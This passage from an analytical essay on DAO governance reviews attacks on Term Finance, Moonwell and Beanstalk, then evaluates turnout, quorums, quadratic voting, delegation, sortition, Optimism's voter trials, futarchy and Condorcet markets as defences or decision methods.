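4. On 23 August the proposal passed. Its first instruction cut the vault's seven-day waiting period to zero, and the money left in the same transaction.

The attacker also bought all the votes in five other vaults by putting $5 into each. The thefts totaled about $8.5 million, or 68% of the assets in Term's vaults, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) puts the cost of the votes at about $951. At the price of ether on the day of the theft, they would have cost about $1,200, so by either figure the attacker took several thousand times what the votes cost.

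In *Term Finance*, written within hours of the theft, Sawinyh (2026) denied that the attacker had a majority, because half an ether bought only 0.017% of the vault's shares. Both this figure and the 91% are correct. They differ almost entirely because of depositors who held shares but had not registered to vote.

Even a depositor who noticed the proposal might have been unable to vote against it. According to BlockSec, the software counted the votes people had when the proposal was created, so registering afterwards was too late. More than an hour after the theft, the vault's largest depositor registered 2,837 shares, nearly 6,000 times as many as the attacker had. Nexus Mutual reports that a late rush to register reduced the attacker's share of the votes to below half in two of the other DAOs, and that depositors' resistance saved two more vaults.

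Similar attacks have succeeded or nearly succeeded elsewhere. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on tokens and won control of software holding $9.5 million on Neutron, a blockchain that was winding down. The attacker took $1.8 million before the network's operators stopped the attack.

Attackers have tried several times to take over the trading and lending project YAM. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reported that in July 2022 an attacker's proposal to take the project's $3.1 million treasury met the quorum before its team stopped it. According to Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026), an attacker with about 504,000 tokens, enough to meet the quorum, submitted a proposal that could have given them control of about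 $337,000. The vote was still pending on 2 September 2026.

### Turnout as a defence

An attacker has to outvote only the people who vote. Suppose a DAO's tokens are worth $100 million and its treasury holds $20 million. If holders of 4.3% of the tokens vote, as in the median DAO, and all of them oppose the attacker, outvoting them takes slightly more than $4.3 million of tokens. The theft is then very profitable even if the tokens become worthless afterwards. It stops being profitable once turnout reaches 20%. (Large purchases would push up the price, so the real threshold is somewhat lower.)

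This is a strong argument for wider participation, and it doesn't require voters to be well informed about most proposals. They only have to recognise a theft, or follow someone who does. Correlated votes, which make a jury less accurate, are useful here. If 3,000 people reject a malicious proposal because they all read the same warning, their votes raise the cost of the attack as much as 3,000 independent judgements would. Partial abstention lowers that cost because it leaves votes unused.

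Moonwell, another lending service, shows both the value of turnout and its limits. In March 2026 an attacker spent about $1,800 on tokens and submitted a proposal that put about $1 million at risk. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* linked the danger to low participation and unevenly distributed tokens. Other holders responded, and at one point 68% of the votes were against the proposal, according to BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control*. But the security firm Blockful warned that the attacker might have more tokens in hidden wallets and vote with them too late for anyone to respond. It urged the team to use its emergency powers rather than rely on the vote.

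More voters also don't help if the attacker deceives them. A Term depositor who followed the instructions on the ballot would have voted for the theft. High turnout is a weaker defence when the voting software counts borrowed tokens. In 2022 an attacker took about $182 million from the Beanstalk project using a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction, so the attacker needed to hold a majority only during that transaction.

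A high quorum can make a DAO more expensive to control, but it can also stop the DAO from deciding anything. In October 2026 the lending project Abracadabra needed a second vote to approve its closure. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that the project first cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000. Anyone willing to spend that much could then have met the quorum alone.

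BlockSec recommends a quorum with a fixed minimum, not just a percentage of registered votes, and a guardian who can cancel a malicious proposal during the waiting period. Term's quorum was a percentage of a very small number of registered votes, and nobody could cancel a proposal. But a guardian who can block a theft may also be able to block a proposal that most members want, so this protection gives a few people more power over everyone else's votes.

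## Field trials of other ways to choose and weigh voters

Quorums and guardians help stop theft, but they don't make an honest vote more accurate. Some organisations have tried to make better decisions by changing how votes count or who casts them, or by using a market instead of a vote.

### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, *n* votes cost *n*² tokens. One vote costs 1 token and ten cost 100, so someone with 100 times as many tokens as another holder can cast only ten times as many votes. Han and colleagues mention the rule as a response to conflicts between large and small holders. It reduces the concentration of voting power but does nothing about weak competence or shared sources.

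Under a square-root rule, the holder of 27,000 tokens in Strnad's hypothetical DAO could cast 164 votes against the 3,000 small members. That would raise the group's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.84, well below the 0.997 it reaches when the holder casts only ten votes. The formula is fixed, so it does not adjust for what the holder knows.

Quadratic voting also has the weakness that a holder can gain votes by spreading tokens over several wallets, which gains nothing under one token, one vote. Under quadratic voting, *T* tokens spread evenly over *k* wallets yield √(*kT*) votes, compared with √*T* from a single wallet.

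| Wallets the holder uses | Tokens in each | Total votes | Collective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 | 164 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 6,750 | 329 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 270 | 1,643 | 0.73 |
| 27,000 | 1 | 27,000 | 0.73 |

Four wallets are enough to wipe out the whole gain. Quadratic voting therefore needs a way to check that each wallet belongs to a different person. Goldfinch's very low registration rate suggests that many token holders will refuse such checks or not bother with them.

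Optimism, a blockchain network, used quadratic voting in the first of its retroactive funding rounds, which reward projects for work they have already done. It then switched to averaging the voters' allocations, and later to taking medians. The first round had no known correct allocation to compare the awards with, so it couldn't show whether quadratic voting made them more accurate.

### Dividing a delegation

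Letting holders divide their votes among several delegates makes it less likely that one delegate collects too many. Strnad proves that it could also produce the optimal weights if voters are independent, everyone knows their own competence, some also know the competence of a few others, and these groups of acquaintances overlap enough to link all the voters.

Suppose that Fay knows how competent Gus is, and Gus knows how competent Hal is.

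1. Each of them divides their votes among the people they know, including themselves, in proportion to the optimal weights. Fay gives Gus two votes for every one she keeps. Gus gives Hal five for every four he keeps.
2. Everyone can see these delegations and combine them. The weights of Fay, Gus and Hal must be in the ratio 2 to 4 to 5, so each person now divides their votes among all three in that ratio.
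3. Everyone casts the votes they have ended up with.

The group ends up with the optimal weights no matter who held the tokens at the start. But if Gus overrates Hal, the mistake passes to everyone else. The method also does little about correlation. If a holder splits votes equally among five equally competent delegates whose judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the holder gets the equivalent of only 1.7 independent delegates.

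The nearest thing to a field test is 0x, a DAO that allows this. Pahari and colleagues found that delegation concentrates votes, and 0x was the one clear exception. We can't tell from one DAO whether this option was the reason, and the researchers measured how votes were distributed, not whether decisions were right.

### Experts and randomly chosen voters

Random selection, also called sortition, replaces a large electorate with a small sample. If each member of the sample has one vote, large holdings no longer matter. Members also have more reason to study the question, because one vote in a hundred is more likely to decide the result than one in several thousand. Bribery also gets harder if the sample keeps changing. Strnad notes that the blockchain Algorand draws a new sample for each step of its operation, so a briber has no fixed target.

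Random sampling loses the information of everyone left out. A sample of 101 from Strnad's 3,000 independent small members would be right with probability 0.69, compared with 0.997 for all of them. Studying would have to raise the sample's competence from 0.525 to about 0.63 to make up the difference. But if all 3,000 followed the same post, sampling would lose nothing.

In two funding rounds in 2024, Optimism invited outsiders to vote alongside its regular voters, members called Citizens. Some of the outsiders were experts it had selected, and others were chosen at random. Optimism's *Citizenship learnings 2024* describes the results.

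| | Round 5, October 2024 | Round 6, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Work rewarded | Optimism's software and the code it depends on | Contributions to Optimism's governance |
| Total award | 8 million OP tokens | 2.4 million OP tokens |
| Guests invited | 28 experts, ranked by their contributions to relevant code | 76 people drawn at random from volunteers |
| Allocation that judges preferred in a blind poll | The experts' | Citizens and Optimism Foundation staff preferred the Citizens'; leading delegates preferred the guests' |

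The experts did vote differently. Carl Cervone, a co-founder of the data group Open Source Observer, analysed the fifth round's 111 ballots in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*. Experts (27 guests and 29 Citizens with a similar coding record) cast 56 of them, and non-experts cast 55. He found that non-experts tended to spread the money more evenly. They cast 21 of the 36 flattest ballots, while experts cast 17 of the 22 steepest. The Ethereum program go-ethereum received about 235,000 tokens and would have received 146,000 more if only experts had voted.

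A voter who can't tell good projects from mediocre ones would probably cast a flat ballot. But people who work on a piece of software may overrate it, so steep ballots aren't necessarily more accurate.

Optimism judged accuracy by asking people which allocation looked more accurate, without telling them whose it was. In the fifth round, about 20 of the 28 respondents (70%) chose the experts' allocation. But 13 of the 28 were guest voters, who may have preferred results that resembled their own even without knowing whose they were. If all 13 chose the experts' allocation, only about seven of the other 15 respondents did.

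In the sixth round the Citizens were arguably the experts, because they knew the governance work firsthand, and the judges disagreed along group lines. Nobody had an independent measure of what each project had contributed, so neither round measured accuracy in the sense of the jury theorems. The polls therefore don't establish Optimism's conclusion from the two rounds that expertise led to more accurate allocations.

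Voters in the sixth round may have shared an error. Cervone's group entered two projects. Its data reports won 88,000 tokens, more than any other entry, while its data infrastructure won 36,000. Cervone (2024), in *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)*, calls the infrastructure the much larger effort and argues that voters reward what they can see. This is one applicant's opinion of its own work, although Cervone also admits that the reports did too well. If Cervone is right, adding more voters of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would overlook the same things.

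The trial was more informative about recruitment. Optimism first invited people at random from its social media followers, and only 2% accepted. At that rate, finding 76 guests would have taken about 3,800 invitations. Some people probably took the message for spam. Optimism then asked for volunteers and got more than 200 in two days. It drew the guests at random from these volunteers, so the selection could only reflect the mix of people who had volunteered. The guests were much like the Citizens, and 26% worked for organisations that had already received retroactive funding.

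Committed members are easier to recruit. Optimism invited 50 Citizens at random to a deliberation with three live sessions, and about half took part, according to its discussion of *Retro Funding 5*.

Optimism also used the voting-bloc entropy of Fábrega and colleagues to check whether the random guests voted less alike than the Citizens. The guests voted less alike in only one of three categories, tools for analysing governance. Optimism thinks the Citizens had similar opinions of these tools because they had used them. If so, their agreement may reflect shared knowledge rather than shared error.

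### Futarchy

Futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, replaces the vote with a betting market. A DAO chooses a measure of success, traders bet on how well each option would do by that measure, and the DAO adopts the option with the best forecast. This addresses weak competence, since people who know little can stay out and those who bet badly lose money. If other traders have enough money to bet the other way, it can also restrain a whale, who has to pay to distort a price.

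In 2025 Optimism compared futarchy with its Grants Council, the committee that normally awards its grants. Each picked five projects from the same list of 22 to receive 100,000 OP tokens apiece. The aim was to increase total value locked across the Superchain, a family of networks that includes Optimism and Base. The measurement period ran 84 days, from 20 March to 12 June.

The traders used play money, and Optimism gave more of it to people who had contributed to its governance, as a stand-in for the larger sums that confident traders would risk in a real market. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, and that nearly nine in ten of the forecasters were new to Optimism's governance. The organisers had filtered out 4,122 suspected bots, which shows how attractive false identities are when people can use them to gain influence without paying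 for it.

The market and the council agreed on two projects, Rocket Pool and SuperForm. The market's five picks then grew about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The market picked the two best performers and the worst one. Each method picked only three projects that the other didn't, so this is weak evidence that either one chooses better.

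The forecasts were far too high. Those for the market's five winners added up to about $239 million, and Optimism puts the overestimate at roughly $200 million. Forecasts that are all inflated by the same amount can still rank projects correctly, but the ranking sometimes depended on luck. The fifth project, which got a grant, and the sixth, which didn't, had prices of 0.41237 and 0.41201.

Play money probably contributed to the inflation, because nobody lost anything by being too optimistic. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* lists prizes totalling 10,000 OP tokens for the best 30 forecasters, and rewarding only those at the top encourages risky bets. Traders who wanted a project to get a grant could also raise its chances by raising its forecast.

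Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later tested whether the grants had caused the growth, using daily data to compare projects just above and below the cut-off. The grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for how each project was already growing. The market may therefore have picked projects that would have grown anyway. A grant does more good at a project that needs it, even if that project ends up smaller.

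Council members objected that they were a poor comparison group. One wrote that they had received little more than names on a spreadsheet and had left some of their choices blank, whereas they normally examine detailed plans. A commenter on Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* added that the exercise had made the council guess like traders. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. Either way, the trial didn't test the council at its normal work. The objecting member suggested comparing the market's choices with projects chosen at random, which would at least have shown whether the market did better than chance.

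The Uniswap Foundation followed with a version in which forecasters had money at stake, described in its *conditional funding markets launch for unichain lending protocols*. Morpho, a lending service, won $100,000 in the first market on 11 July 2025. Uniswap's announcement, *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1* (2025), reports no accuracy figures, as it came a month before anyone could check the forecasts against the results.

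Decision markets can have problems even when traders bet real money. The essay *where are all the decision markets* points out that few people know enough to bet on one organisation's internal choices, and that attracting them takes a lot of money. Some DAOs add another problem by using their own token's price as the measure of success. A trader may correctly expect a decision to add 1% to the price and still lose money because the whole market falls by 10%.

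### Markets that imitate optimal weights

Under strict assumptions, a market can give each person's judgement the optimal weight without anyone measuring competence. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, prove this for traders who start with equal money, have independent information and know how reliable it is. The result depends on how much each trader is willing to risk:

- Traders who care only about their expected winnings bet everything they have. The market then favours the same option as a simple majority.
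- Traders whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth bet more when they are surer. The price equals their average belief, which gives each person a weight proportional to 2*p* − 1.
- If a tax also takes a growing share of large winnings, the weights approach the optimal ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) as the tax rises.

Suppose a trader who is right with probability 0.8 favours A, and three who are each right with probability 0.6 favour B. A simple majority picks B. The average belief in A is exactly 0.5, so the second market is undecided. The optimal weights total 1.39 for A and 1.22 for B, so a market with a high enough tax picks A, the option more likely to be right.

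Real traders start with unequal amounts of money. A rich trader would move the price more than a poor one with the same information, so influence would again be concentrated, this time among the rich.

Strnad suggests using AI agents as the traders, since programmers could give them equal budgets and exactly the required attitude to risk. Making the agents independent would be harder, because those that share a model or sources would tend to make the same mistakes. If five agents are each right with probability 0.8, all five are wrong about three times in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in five if they always err together. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that users can't tell from the answers alone whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. Strnad proposes assigning agents to different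 sources or giving less weight to agents that share one, and calls the system an exercise in imagination for now.

### Auctions for temporary control

*Economic DAO Governance* (Strnad, 2024) proposes an auction, which anyone can start, as a remedy for entrenched control. Bidders promise to raise the total value of the tokens and say how much of the increase they want to keep. The bidder who promises the other holders the largest gain wins. If the tokens are worth $100 million, a bidder who promises to raise their value to $112 million and keep $1 million beats one who promises $115 million and wants $5 million, because the other holders would gain $11 million instead of $10 million.

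The winner runs the DAO for a limited time and puts up a deposit that compensates the other holders if the promised gain doesn't appear. Another bidder can take over through a new auction. If no one does, the DAO returns to voting. This addresses concentration, because a whale can't keep control against a better offer. The winner also has a stronger incentive to study its decisions, because it bears all the gains and losses from them.

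Strnad proposes a design but doesn't report a trial of it. The design suits only DAOs whose token price reflects what their members value, and it leaves one party in charge during the control period. The deposit also limits who can bid, since someone with a good plan but little money couldn't guarantee the result.
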